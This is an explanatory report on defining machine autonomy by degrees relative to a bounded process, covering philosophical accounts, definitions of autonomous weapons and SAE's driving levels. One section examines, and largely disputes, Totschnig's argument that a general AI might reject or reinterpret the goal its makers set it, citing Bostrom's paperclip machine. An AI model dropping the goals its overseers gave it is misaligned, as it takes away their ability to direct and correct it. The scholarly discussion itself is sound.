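# Defining machine autonomy by degrees, relative to a bounded process

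## What it means to call a machine autonomous in a process

In engineering, an autonomous machine carries out a piece of work without help from a person. People apply the word to self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots, weapons, household robots and computer programs, often with different meanings. One way to make the word precise is to define it relative to a process, a series of steps with a stated beginning, end and result, such as filling a prescription. A machine is fully autonomous in a process if it performs every step without human intervention, and autonomous to a lesser degree if people do or approve some of the steps.

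Once a robot vacuum cleaner leaves its charging dock, it detects the furniture, cleans the floor and returns to the dock without anyone steering it. Its owner decided that the floor should be cleaned, cleared the cables off the carpet beforehand and will empty the dust container later. The machine therefore performs every step between leaving the dock and returning to it, but only a few of the steps involved in keeping a house clean. Philosophers also use "autonomy" to mean self-government, in which an agent sets its own ends or principles, but a vacuum cleaner can be autonomous in cleaning a floor without doing that.

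### The parts of the definition

A complete claim has this form:

> System S is autonomous to degree d in process P, under conditions C, with respect to the people who could intervene.

A step is any part of the process that someone could assign to a person or a machine. The operating conditions C are the circumstances in which the process is to run, such as the place, the weather or the type of input. The process and its conditions together make up the scope of the claim. Human intervention is something a person does between the start and end of the process that performs, approves, corrects or redirects a step, such as lifting the vacuum cleaner off a rug. An owner who watches and could intervene, but doesn't, is only supervising.

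Calling a machine autonomous is most misleading when the process is left out. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, argues in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015) that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous or semiautonomous without specifying the task. His example is a car that drives itself from one point to another while a person still picks the destination. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) applies the point to the use of force, which it divides into tasks such as tracking targets, selecting which to attack, timing the shot and homing in. A missile that homes in on a target selected by an officer is autonomous in homing but not in selection. Calling it simply "an autonomous weapon" leaves out who selected the target, which is what most people want to know.

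The conditions matter because the same machine may need help in one place but not in another. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy*, a guide for people working on law and technology, describes an aircraft that plans its own route for part of a trip, while people do the planning where the risk is higher.

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, offer a way to write such conditions down exactly. They specify a task environment as ⟨S, I, G, F, τ⟩. Here S is the set of possible states of the world (not the system, as above), I the states in which the task may start, G the goal states, F the rule by which one state leads to another, and τ a time limit. In their example a thermostat has 20 minutes to bring a room to a chosen temperature or below, from a starting point anywhere between −30 and 30 °C. They then compare two sets: BP, all the courses of events that the machine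 can produce within the time limit, and SP, those among them that reach a goal state. The ratio of their sizes is what they call fulfillment:

fulfillment = |SP| / |BP|

The thermostat has a fulfillment of 1, provided that the air conditioner is powerful enough and the time limit long enough. With a weaker air conditioner or a shorter limit, the same thermostat would fail from the hottest starting temperatures, and the ratio would fall. Fulfillment therefore shows how much a claim about a machine depends on the conditions. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of a ground robot, which will fail if it begins its task by being dropped from an airplane. Fulfillment is no substitute for the degree d, however, because it counts successes and not steps.

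Someone who calls a machine autonomous usually has one person in mind and can easily forget the others who could intervene. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck under a chair, and a technician in a distant call center takes over the controls and drives it out. The machine has worked independently of its owner but not of the technician. An unqualified claim that a machine is fully autonomous means that it works independently of everyone, including its owner, its maker, remote operators and passers-by.

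Unless the speaker states the degree, a listener can't tell whether an "autonomous" machine performs all, most, or only some of the steps in the process.

### Where the parts come from

Some earlier research on software agents, programs that pursue goals on someone's behalf, treated autonomy as a relation. Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) claimed that autonomy is relational, and analyzed autonomy from the environment separately from autonomy from others. He and Rino Falcone then developed the relation between agents into a theory of delegation. In their *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, written for a 1999 symposium, a client A delegates a task, defined as an action and its result, to a contractor B. The less fully A specifies the task, the more of the checking A gives up or hands over, or the more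 of the decisions A delegates, "the more autonomous B is of A regarding that task." B's autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and is relative to both A and the task.

In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) describe the relation more generally, saying that an agent is either autonomous from its environment or other agents, with respect to a resource it needs and a goal it is to achieve, or dependent on them.

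The philosopher Vincent Müller reached a similar definition in a different way. In *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, Müller (2012) began with a yes-or-no definition, on which an agent X is autonomous from another agent Y exactly when Y supplies no input to X's pursuit of its goals. Because input can be greater or smaller, he settled on a definition with degrees, on which X is more autonomous from Y the less input Y supplies. He also allowed the relation to be narrowed to one type of input or one ability, such as spatial orientation. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, his later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls the technical notion of autonomy in robotics "relative and gradual", where "relative" means relative to human control.

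These accounts disagree on two points that affect the definition. One is whether a machine can be autonomous from its surroundings as well as from people. Castelfranchi and Falcone think it can. Müller disagrees, and would not call an animal less autonomous because it can live only in one particular cave. This report follows Müller in the definition it uses, which counts surroundings among the conditions C and allows only people to intervene.

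The other, deeper disagreement is about discretion. Falcone and Castelfranchi measure autonomy largely by how much the client leaves for the contractor to decide. A contractor that executes a completely specified plan has only what they call executive autonomy, the lowest kind. On their account, a vacuum cleaner that follows a fixed path has little autonomy, even if no person touches it from start to finish. Under the process definition, it is fully autonomous in cleaning that floor. They have a good reason to care about discretion, since a client often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge to specify a task completely and has to leave some of it open. But "degree of autonomy" here refers to how much people do, which is a different quantity from how much the machine decides.

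### Relative to a process, and a matter of degree

The definition contains two claims, that a machine's autonomy is relative to a process and that autonomy comes in degrees. They are easy to confuse, but a person can accept either one and reject the other.

Autonomy can be relative to a process without being a matter of degree. The University of Queensland guide describes an autopilot that holds course and altitude, a more sophisticated system that plots a course and avoids obstacles, and an aircraft that lands by instruments, while people still do the refueling. Someone who thinks of autonomy as all or nothing can answer yes for holding course, navigation and landing, and no for refueling. Müller's formula also gives yes-or-no answers, but they change with the other agent instead of the process.

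Ranking whole machines by autonomy, with a remote-controlled toy at the bottom and a planetary rover near the top, treats autonomy as a matter of degree but ignores what each machine is doing. Many writers have proposed scales of levels, or ordered and named ranks, which people may be tempted to apply to entire machines. Scharre objects that no single spectrum exists for such a ranking to follow, and he seems right. Until someone names the process, we can't say whether an aircraft that lands itself but can't refuel is more autonomous than a robot that refuels aircraft but can't fly.

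Together, the two claims limit what comparisons between machines can show. Two vacuum cleaners that clean the same floor under the same conditions may differ in their degree of autonomy, and comparing them is informative. A vacuum cleaner that performs every step of cleaning a floor also has a higher degree of autonomy in its process than a surgical robot that performs half the steps of an operation has in its own, but this doesn't show which machine is more advanced.

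### Full autonomy as a claim about every step

Suppose process P consists of steps p₁ to pₙ. System S is fully autonomous in P, under conditions C, exactly when S performs every step and no person performs, approves, corrects or redirects any of them. A single step that fails this test is enough to refute a claim that S is fully autonomous in P under C.

A pharmacy machine reads a prescription, picks the drug, counts the tablets, and fills and labels the bottle. A pharmacist then approves the bottle before it goes to the patient. If her approval is a step in filling a prescription, the machine is not fully autonomous in filling prescriptions, even if the approval takes four seconds and she has never rejected a bottle. The manufacturer could still claim full autonomy in a shorter process that ends with the labeled bottle. That claim may well be true, but a hospital manager who heard only "fully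 autonomous" could not tell which process the manufacturer meant.

The University of Queensland guide suggests that people might agree to call an aircraft autonomous if it can taxi, take off, navigate and land by itself. "Autonomous" would then be shorthand for autonomy in the functions they judged critical, since people would still load, refuel and maintain the aircraft.

Scharre goes further and calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term. He means full autonomy without qualification, and he points out that no system will perform every possible military task on its own and that people will still choose its mission. His argument is sound against that unqualified sense, but it doesn't apply to a claim of full autonomy in a named process, where the steps are finite and an observer can check each one.

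He also records a common military usage in which "fully autonomous" means that people are unable to intervene once the machine is running. That usage excludes any supervised machine, whereas the process definition includes one if the supervisor doesn't intervene in any step. Readers of documents on weapons should check which sense the writer intends, especially since, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, different groups use competing definitions of "autonomous weapons."

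### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Many writers reserve "autonomous" for the more sophisticated machines and call the rest "automatic" or "automated". According to Scharre, "automatic" usually describes devices with simple mechanical responses, such as toasters, trip wires and old thermostats. "Automated" usually describes more complex systems that follow rules, in which he includes programmable thermostats and self-driving cars. Some people use "autonomous" only for machines that learn or direct themselves and whose behavior nobody could predict by inspecting the code, such as a thermostat that learns its household's habits. Scharre adds that these classes have no clear boundaries.

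Other writers distinguish automation from autonomy differently. Goodrich and colleagues report that people often contrast automation, as a fixed pattern of actions, with autonomy, as the ability to take account of changes in the environment. By that test, a toaster that heats every kind of bread for the same time is automated, while one that senses how brown the toast is would count as autonomous. An old mechanical thermostat also has some claim to be autonomous because it responds to the temperature of the room, although in the usage Scharre describes it is merely automatic.

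Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, draw a firmer distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. In their account, an automatic system, such as a driverless subway, has a fixed set of tasks, cannot learn and is highly predictable, while an autonomous system learns from its surroundings and adapts to them. They deny that independence from people can be the basis of autonomy, partly because both kinds of system may run a process from start to finish without human intervention. This is the best case against the process definition, because two machines that have needed equally little intervention may behave very differently when something unexpected happens.

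Still, a machine can meet one of their criteria and fail another. Pianca and Santucci describe robots that develop complex and unpredictable behavior without any learning, simply because their bodies interact with the physical world. Müller similarly observes that scripted programs can surprise their makers when enough factors combine. The distinction between automation and autonomy does not by itself settle what to call a robot that is unpredictable but doesn't learn. Even writers who draw the distinction have trouble keeping to it. Pianca and Santucci cite a 2021 paper that separates automation from autonomy and then uses "levels of automation" and "levels of autonomy" interchangeably.

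The process definition does not require a machine to be sophisticated. A driverless train that performs every step of a journey is fully autonomous in that journey, whether it learns or follows a timetable and a set of rules. Learning can change the range of conditions in which the machine manages without people, which should be recorded in C. A drawback of this definition is that very simple devices also qualify. A toaster is fully autonomous in heating a slice of bread for two minutes, and a thermostat is fully autonomous in holding a room at a set temperature. Goodrich and colleagues accept this result for the thermostat, which they describe as needing no human input but being capable of few interesting behaviors. The thermostat lacks generality, which is the number of different processes a machine can carry out, and a high degree of autonomy in one process is not evidence of generality.

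## Choosing between independence in a process and self-government

Someone who asks whether a machine is autonomous may want to know whether it can do a job without help, or whether it decides for itself what is worth doing. The answers can differ. A robot vacuum cleaner may need little help to clean a floor, but it doesn't decide whether the floor should be clean. A patient who cannot dress or eat without a nurse may still decide for herself how she wants to live. Anyone making or judging a claim about autonomy therefore first has to choose whether it is about independence in a process or about self-government.

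### The case for independence in a process

Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, uses "autonomy" "in a more technical sense as operating independently of external intervention," rather than in the sense of self-government that comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Her example is also a robotic vacuum cleaner. She usefully ranks agents on intelligence and autonomy separately. A chess program that finds brilliant moves but needs a person to move every piece is intelligent but not very independent in playing a game on a real board. A cheap robotic vacuum cleaner may be independent in cleaning a floor without being very intelligent.

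Heather Roff, who writes on autonomous weapons, made the same distinction in 2013. Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote her view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that machine autonomy is "fundamentally different than philosophical or moral autonomy" because it is only the ability to act without someone or something immediately directing the action.

The main advantage of this sense of autonomy is that people can check how much of it a machine has. An observer who watches a pharmacy machine fill prescriptions can record which steps the machine performed and which a pharmacist performed, without knowing whether the machine has a will. This sense also distinguishes existing machines from one another. A hospital choosing between two pharmacy machines can compare them by the number of steps that need a pharmacist, which might be two for one machine and nine for the other. Asking whether each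 machine sets its own ends would not help the hospital choose, because no machine on the market does.

A common objection is that a machine never really acts independently, because its programmers made all its decisions in advance. Misselhorn answers that a chess program's developers cannot say which move it will choose in a given position, and that it plays far better than they do, so it makes little sense to call the moves theirs. She concedes that the software still determines every move, and that her point is about what people can predict and control. The objection matters less than it seems to for a claim about a process, because the programmers finished their work before the game began and performed none of the steps between the first move and the last. Their work would count only if the claim covered the longer process of writing a chess program and then winning a game with it.

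A more serious complaint is that the technical sense leaves out what the word "autonomy" has meant for most of its history.

### The case for self-government

The word "autonomy" joins the Greek for "self" and "law". Gransche recounts in *Normgiving Technology?* (2024) that in antiquity it meant a state's right to make its own laws, free from foreign domination and from tyranny at home. Kant applied it to persons. On his account, a rational being both obeys the moral law and is its author, and rejects any personal rule of action that could not serve as a law for everyone. Such a person may find her principles in her society or its traditions, provided she acknowledges them as binding on herself and could have rejected them.

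By this standard, Gransche argues, machines are heteronomous, meaning that they follow laws others have made, because they cannot refuse. A person can accept a rule as valid for everybody and still make an exception of herself, but he thinks no robot could judge that all robots should follow a rule and that it won't do so just now. A self-driving car that picks the fastest route applies criteria that people gave it. A car that governed itself could decline to go to Munich because it would rather run its engine at 4,000 revolutions per minute and enjoy the vibration. Such a car would be of no use to anyone, which may be why engineers don't try to build one. Learning doesn't make a machine self-governing either, in his view, because it revises its own criteria by rules of learning that people supplied.

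People also get their aims from outside, from their genes, their upbringing and their fear of punishment. Gransche replies that these influences condition people without determining them, because they often conflict and a person can act against any one of them. On this view, self-government depends on the ability to refuse an influence. Elsewhere he makes the stronger claim that a machine is heteronomous because someone constructed it. His case for this is weaker, since he would need to explain why being built rules out self-government when having evolved does not. He sets aside as speculative whether a future machine could have the equivalent of a will.

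Gransche therefore calls "autonomous" a metaphor when people apply it to machines. He does not want to forbid the metaphor, and points out that Kant himself took the word from states and applied it to persons. But he wants readers to notice which meaning is being used, so he and his colleagues distinguish three levels. Normative autonomy is the freedom to choose or reject purposes, strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose how to achieve a given purpose, and operational autonomy is the freedom to choose the means, such as how hard to brake. An autopilot that follows a set route has operational autonomy, and one that selects the route also has strategic autonomy, but people chose the purpose of the trip in both cases. Gransche thinks people can hand over strategic and operational autonomy to machines, but not normative autonomy.

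Even engineers sometimes confuse independence in a process with self-government. Gransche cites a 2002 paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory on measuring the autonomy of unmanned aircraft. Its author distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones by writing that an autonomous system "has free will."

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, agrees with Gransche about the machines of today but not about what is possible. He finds the engineering sense "oddly weak", because it takes for granted that the machine has a fixed goal and concerns only how the machine pursues it. He then argues that an artificial agent could come to govern itself. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI have denied this, with an argument that he sets out roughly as follows:

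1. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal, the goal that all its other goals serve.
2. Replacing the final goal would make that goal less likely to be achieved.
3. A rational agent will therefore never replace its final goal.

People sometimes change their deepest aims, but defenders of the argument say this happens because evolution left human motives muddled, and that a well-designed machine would not have this flaw. Totschnig accepts that this answer has some force. His main objection is that the argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world, when the goal depends on that understanding in two ways.

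A machine has to work out what its goal means. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, imagined a machine that turns the whole universe into paper clips because its makers told it to produce them. Totschnig borrows a question from another philosopher, Steve Petersen, who asks whether an object shaped like a paper clip still counts as one when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. If the machine concludes that it doesn't, it will stop well short of converting the universe. Exact technical specifications would not remove the problem, because technical terms rest on scientific theories, which change. For example, a chemist today would hardly know how to follow an order to collect phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off.

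The other question is whether the goal is worth pursuing at all. Totschnig reasons that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only because of some value behind it, and would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognized.

The argument from meaning shows that a machine may do something its makers did not expect. But a clerk who interprets an ambiguous instruction is still following instructions, and Totschnig himself claims only that reinterpretation amounts to self-government "for all practical purposes." The argument from validity would establish more, but Totschnig is wrong to call it incontrovertible, because understanding a value is different from caring about it. A historian can know exactly what honor required of a duelist without feeling any need to fight. If Bostrom is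 right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a machine could understand all of ethics and still go on making paper clips. Totschnig has shown that it is far from obvious that a self-governing machine is impossible, but not that a general AI would become one.

Others have questioned the terms of the dispute. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer science commentary on his article, points to a gap between goals in the ordinary sense and the fixed, measurable quantity that often stands in for a goal in an AI system. Segerdahl (2022) suspects that philosophers in this debate feel obliged to project the right image of human beings onto future AI, and wonders whether that aim is meaningful.

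Totschnig's title can also mislead. By "full autonomy" he means self-government, not full autonomy in a process.

### Whether control connects the two senses

Wheeler, a philosopher, tries to connect the two senses in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. He starts from the idea that a thing has some autonomy when it controls its own behavior and lacks autonomy when outside forces control what it does. This kind of control doesn't require controlling every cause. A soccer player who allows for the wind controls his free kick, even though he can't control the wind.

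Wheeler then borrows three measures of control from Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist:

- how far an agent's own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behavior
- how far those mechanisms arise within the agent and not from a designer's plan, much as flocking arises among simulated birds that each follow three simple rules about their neighbors
- how far the agent can reflect on those mechanisms and change them

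The higher an agent scores on the three measures, the more autonomous it is. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must also be able to form its own plan of life and revise it in the light of experience. He does not think this rules out self-government in machines. Part of self-government is taking on new beliefs, desires and values as evidence comes in. Some researchers think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, a method for updating probabilities on new evidence, and AI researchers have long used that method.

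Boden's account of how a mechanism could acquire self-government little by little is plausible, but it does not measure independence in a process. A vacuum cleaner that follows a fixed path scores close to zero on all three of her measures, and it also scores poorly on Falcone and Castelfranchi's account. A robot that learns from long experience but asks its owner to approve every movement scores well on Boden's first measure, yet has little independence. The word "control" covers both control over how the work gets done and control over what the work is for, but this does not put the two on a single scale.

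Wheeler also recognizes a milder sense of autonomy, in which people hand over a significant degree of control to a machine within its domain. This is much closer to independence in a process. To the extent that a self-driving car must consult a person, on board or remote, before it classifies an object or acts, he would not call it autonomous.

Wheeler ends by suggesting that self-government might ease some worries about machines that are autonomous only in the milder sense, though he admits this is speculative. A weapon or a car that could reflect on how its actions affect sentient beings, and adjust its plans, might cause less unintended harm. But people who let a machine revise its plans may not like the revisions, as with Gransche's car that declines to go to Munich. Wheeler also grants that the machine would first need a demonstrable understanding of human beings and empathy for them.

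Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, also starts from control but reaches the opposite conclusion. She holds that the control that makes a person autonomous includes responding to reasons and answering to other people for one's actions. AI systems do not take part in that exchange, so she considers the likeness between autonomous people and autonomous systems superficial.

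### Stricter definitions of autonomous weapons

Some official definitions, such as NATO's, require more than independence but less than self-government. NATO calls a system automated if it follows predetermined rules to a predictable result. An autonomous system "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals", using what it has learned about its situation, and may act in ways nobody predicted.

Definitions of autonomous weapons show how much depends on such additions. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organizations, including NATO. Three of these appear below, along with a 2023 American definition and a 2026 definition from a United Nations group of governmental experts, both of which Lundgren and Wood quote.

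| Definition | What the weapon or system must be like |
|---|---|
| US Department of Defense (2023) | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts if an operator could override it. |
| UN expert group (2026), lethal weapons only | It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by the person operating it. |
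| France (2016), lethal weapons only | It works with no human supervision and no link to the chain of command, and most likely learns by itself. |
| China (2018), lethal weapons only | It carries out the whole task without human intervention, nobody can stop it, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. |
| UK Ministry of Defence (2017, since replaced) | It understands "higher-level intent and direction" and can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. |

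Suppose a ship has a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, while the crew watches and can switch it off. The gun is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not under the French one, because the crew supervises it, or the Chinese one, because the crew can stop it. It would also have failed the British test, because it doesn't understand its commander's intent. The UN wording is harder to apply. The gun fires at missiles, not people, but falling debris could kill someone, and Lundgren and Wood complain that "capable of" therefore covers many weapons designed only to destroy objects.

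A government can thus truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while owning weapons that another government calls autonomous. The British ministry declared, in the same document that set out its demanding definition, that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Taddeo and Blanchard quote the organization Article 36, which warned that such statements could look progressive without limiting what the UK might build. In 2022 the ministry adopted a less demanding definition, though it was still narrower than the American one.

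Taddeo and Blanchard wanted a definition that was neutral between the sides. Theirs describes an artificial agent that can, at a minimum, change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. People deploy it to exert physical force on a person or object, and it can identify, select or attack the target unaided. It "may also" be able to change its own transition rules, which determine how it passes from one internal state to another. An agent can meet this definition and still be under human control.

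### Lundgren and Wood's framework

In a draft dated November 3, 2026, Lundgren and Wood doubt that any single definition is adequate. They treat definitions as tools and judge them mainly by how well they serve the people who use them. For example, engineers are right to keep using Newton's definitions, even though physicists know they are not strictly correct. In Lundgren and Wood's view, a good starting definition should be as accurate as possible, useful, and acceptable to both scientists and non-scientists. It should not prejudge later arguments, depend on whether what it defines exists yet, or tie a broad technology to one particular use.

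They find three faults in the broad definition, using the American wording as their example. Read literally, it includes human soldiers and other living things, such as the bats that American researchers hoped to fit with incendiary devices in the Second World War. It excludes a weapon that has temporarily broken down, because the weapon cannot select or engage anything in that state. And it is too broad to be very useful, since it could cover both a drone with missiles and a chatbot that chooses strangers online and sends them propaganda. A few extra words fix the first two faults. The third is more serious, because a rule suited to the drone would make little sense for the chatbot.

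Their objections to strict definitions focus on Taddeo and Blanchard, and vary in strength. They are right that "physical force" excludes cyberattacks and the jamming of communications, which can matter greatly in a modern war. They are also right to object to defining a weapon by the purpose of its deployment. Under such a definition, an armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its owners sent it out only to take pictures, and a self-driving car would become one if an insurgent rammed a gate with it.

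Lundgren and Wood's objection to the word "agent" is less convincing. They say an agent must be able to take responsibility for its choices, so only machines in science fiction would qualify. But Misselhorn calls a chess program an agent because it pursues a goal intelligently, and she denies that such systems bear moral responsibility. Taddeo and Blanchard need the word only in this weaker sense.

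Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition to which people add terms as needed. They define an autonomous system as a machine-based system that, once activated and if working properly, can identify and pursue processes "without contemporaneous human input." The processes must further a broader goal set by a human deployer. An autonomous weapon is a machine-based weapon that can identify, select and engage targets under the same conditions. People using the definition then specify the weapon's level of autonomy, whether it can learn or rewrite its own program, and which of its functions are autonomous. They may add whether its designers meant it to kill, and whether it targets people or objects. Other optional terms cover movement, swarming, explosive force, electronic and cyber warfare, and operations aimed at what people believe.

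This is close to defining autonomy relative to a process. Both approaches ask for a degree and for the functions or steps it applies to, and "contemporaneous" means much the same as "between the start and end of the process". But Lundgren and Wood's examples include no term for the operating conditions, such as weather or terrain, or for who might intervene. They say their list is incomplete, so both could be added. Their definitions also describe what a working machine *can* do, whereas a claim about a process describes what the machine does. If a drone could select its own targets but its operator selects every one, it is an autonomous weapon by their definition but has a low degree of autonomy in the attack it is carrying out.

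Their description of autonomy as a scale from simple automatic devices to full moral agents is hard to reconcile with their claim that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a morally relevant sense. If that claim is true, a machine can take over more and more steps of a process without getting any closer to moral agency, so the scale mixes independence with self-government.

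### Whether strict definitions prejudge the debate

Lundgren and Wood's most serious objection to strict definitions is that such definitions settle the debate about autonomous weapons in advance. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. It also prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit. A weapon that keeps learning in the field may behave differently than it did in testing, so Lundgren and Wood think it almost certainly could not satisfy these rules. On their view, if the definition of "autonomous weapon" includes learning, every autonomous weapon would be illegal before anyone had examined it.

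This mostly fails as a charge against Taddeo and Blanchard. Their definition says that a weapon "may also" be able to change its transition rules, so that ability is optional. The definition does require a change of internal states, but on an ordinary reading a fixed program does that every time it updates its estimate of where the target is. A homing missile could meet the requirement with the same software it had on the test range. Lundgren and Wood say that deploying any system with this capacity would be illegal, but on that reading their claim would cover a great many guided weapons. They have better evidence in two later papers by Taddeo and Blanchard. Lundgren and Wood say that these papers rely on the definition but make criticisms that hold only for weapons that learn in the field. If they are right, the problem lies in how the two later papers apply the definition.

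The charge is much stronger against the Chinese wording of 2018. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful under the Protocol, so a ban on autonomous weapons in this sense would prohibit very little that is now legal. The former British wording prejudged the debate differently, by setting a standard that no existing machine could meet. Taddeo and Blanchard agree with Lundgren and Wood on this point, objecting that definitions of futuristic weapons draw attention away from the weapons states are already developing.

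Still, a definition can pick out a class of illegal things without being biased. Nobody thinks the phrase "learning weapon" prejudges anything, although the same legal argument applies to learning weapons under any name. The argument also depends on the factual premise that nobody can adequately test a weapon that keeps learning, which an opponent can dispute. Lundgren and Wood accept that a definition can single out such a class, since they recommend naming the ability to learn in refined definitions so that states can consider banning weapons that have it. Giving the narrow class the broad name does harm, because a reader who sees a proof that "autonomous weapons" are illegal may think it covers the ship's gun, which doesn't learn.

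Broad definitions can also bias a debate. Lundgren and Wood observe that the American wording covers landmines and missile interceptors, which armies have used for decades. An opponent of new rules could cite those weapons to make any restriction on autonomous weapons look absurd. Since both broad and strict definitions can prejudge the debate, it is better to state the disputed properties, such as learning or the lack of an off switch, separately from the word "autonomous". Lundgren and Wood's added terms make this possible.

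### Which sense suits which purpose

Independence in a process is the right sense of autonomy for anyone who needs to know what people will still have to do. A hospital manager planning a night shift, an airline deciding how many pilots to put in a cockpit, and an inspector checking a manufacturer's advertisement all need to know which steps a machine performs by itself. They do not need a theory of the will, and the answer "no machine is truly autonomous" would not help them.

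Self-government is the relevant concept for someone asking whether a machine might one day reject the goal its makers gave it, or whether it could be morally responsible for its actions. Counting the steps a machine performs without help won't answer either question. A machine could complete a year-long process alone without ever questioning its purpose, and if Totschnig is right, a machine that stops every hour for a person's approval might still come to doubt whether the work is worth doing.

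People who write rules usually need to specify independence in a process together with one or more named properties. A state that wants to prohibit weapons that change their behavior after testing should write "weapons that learn after deployment" into the treaty. If it writes only "autonomous weapons", another state can sign, adopt the old British definition, and change nothing.

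## Drawing the boundary of the process

Anyone making a claim about a machine's independence in a process has to say where the process starts and stops. Otherwise, two people can agree on everything the machine did and still disagree about whether it was fully autonomous, because one of them had a shorter process in mind. Whoever makes the claim should therefore write down the beginning, the end, the result, the steps and the operating conditions before anyone grades the machine.

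### A pharmacy machine with ten steps

The following pharmacy is an invented example. It has a machine that helps to fill prescriptions, and its manager divides the work into ten steps:

1. Receive the prescription.
2. Confirm the patient's identity.
3. Check for dangerous interactions with the patient's other drugs.
4. Find the drug in stock.
5. Pick it from the shelf.
6. Count the tablets.
7. Pack them.
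8. Label the package.
9. Check the package against the prescription.
10. Release it to the patient.

The pharmacist does steps 3 and 9, and the machine does the rest.

The beginning and end should be events that an observer can recognize without knowing how well the machine works. This process begins when a prescription reaches the pharmacy's computer and ends when a hatch opens and the patient can take the package. "When the machine starts work" would be a poor beginning, because the manufacturer could say the machine starts work at step 4, after the pharmacist has checked for interactions.

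The result is what must be true at the end for the process to have succeeded. Here, the right patient should have the right number of the right tablets, correctly labeled. The manager needs to state this separately from the end, because the hatch can open on a package of the wrong tablets. She also has to allow for prescriptions that nobody should fill. If the pharmacist finds a dangerous interaction at step 3, the correct result is a refusal, which would count as a failure if the definition included only released packages.

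The steps have to cover all the work between the beginning and the end, whoever does it. A manufacturer describing its own product will naturally list what the product does, which would omit steps 3 and 9. It is safer to follow some prescriptions through the pharmacy, write down what everyone does, and include any work the machine creates, such as clearing jams.

Finally, the manager records the operating conditions. The machine handles electronic prescriptions for tablets that it has in stock, but not handwritten prescriptions or liquids. She also needs to decide what happens if the conditions stop holding partway through. Suppose the machine has 20 tablets left and the prescription calls for 30. The process could end there, with a notice that the machine cannot fill the prescription, or the pharmacist could fetch ten more tablets so that the process can continue, which would count as an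 intervention.

### The driving task

Engineers who classify self-driving cars have had to settle the same questions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known by its number, J3016, is a standard from a large association of engineers. It sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5, according to how they and people share what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task. This task has six parts:

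- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the road, which includes detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning maneuvers
- making the vehicle noticeable, with lights, the horn, signals or gestures

The driving task does not include deciding when to travel, where to go or which points to pass on the way. Even at Level 5, the highest level, people may make these decisions. In one of SAE International's examples, an owner sends an empty Level 5 car to an airport to collect family members. Leaving out the destination is reasonable, because a taxi passenger also chooses where to go, and we don't count that as driving.

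To reach Level 1, a system has to keep performing its part of the task, responding to events as they come. Adaptive cruise control does this by keeping a distance from the car in front. Ordinary cruise control doesn't qualify, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify either, because it acts only for a moment and the driver's role stays the same.

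SAE International uses the term "operational design domain" for the operating conditions a system is designed to handle. These can include the place, weather, time of day, kind of road and traffic. For example, a vehicle may be designed to drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another may be a truck designed to carry parts by day from a port to a distribution center 30 miles away, always by the same roads.

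Such conditions can change during a trip. SAE International describes a highway system that needs visible lane lines. When the lines fade briefly, the system keeps driving by using its map and following the vehicle ahead. When they disappear for longer, it alerts a person to take over. Engineers call the response to such a situation, or to a breakdown, the fallback. It may mean driving on by hand, or bringing the car to a stable stop where a crash is less likely.

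The fallback is a separate job from driving, and a system that can do one may be unable to do the other. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. At Level 4 the system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. If an important part fails in a Level 4 car in a city center, the car might turn on its hazard lights, park at the side of the road and call for assistance. A Level 3 system may also manage this when there is an empty shoulder, but it stays at Level 3 because it cannot do so every time.

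### How the levels follow

The levels depend on who performs each part of the driving task, who handles the fallback, and whether the system works only in limited conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No system to limit |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Mostly driver | Driver | Limited |
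| 2 | System | Mostly driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | All conditions in which people can drive |

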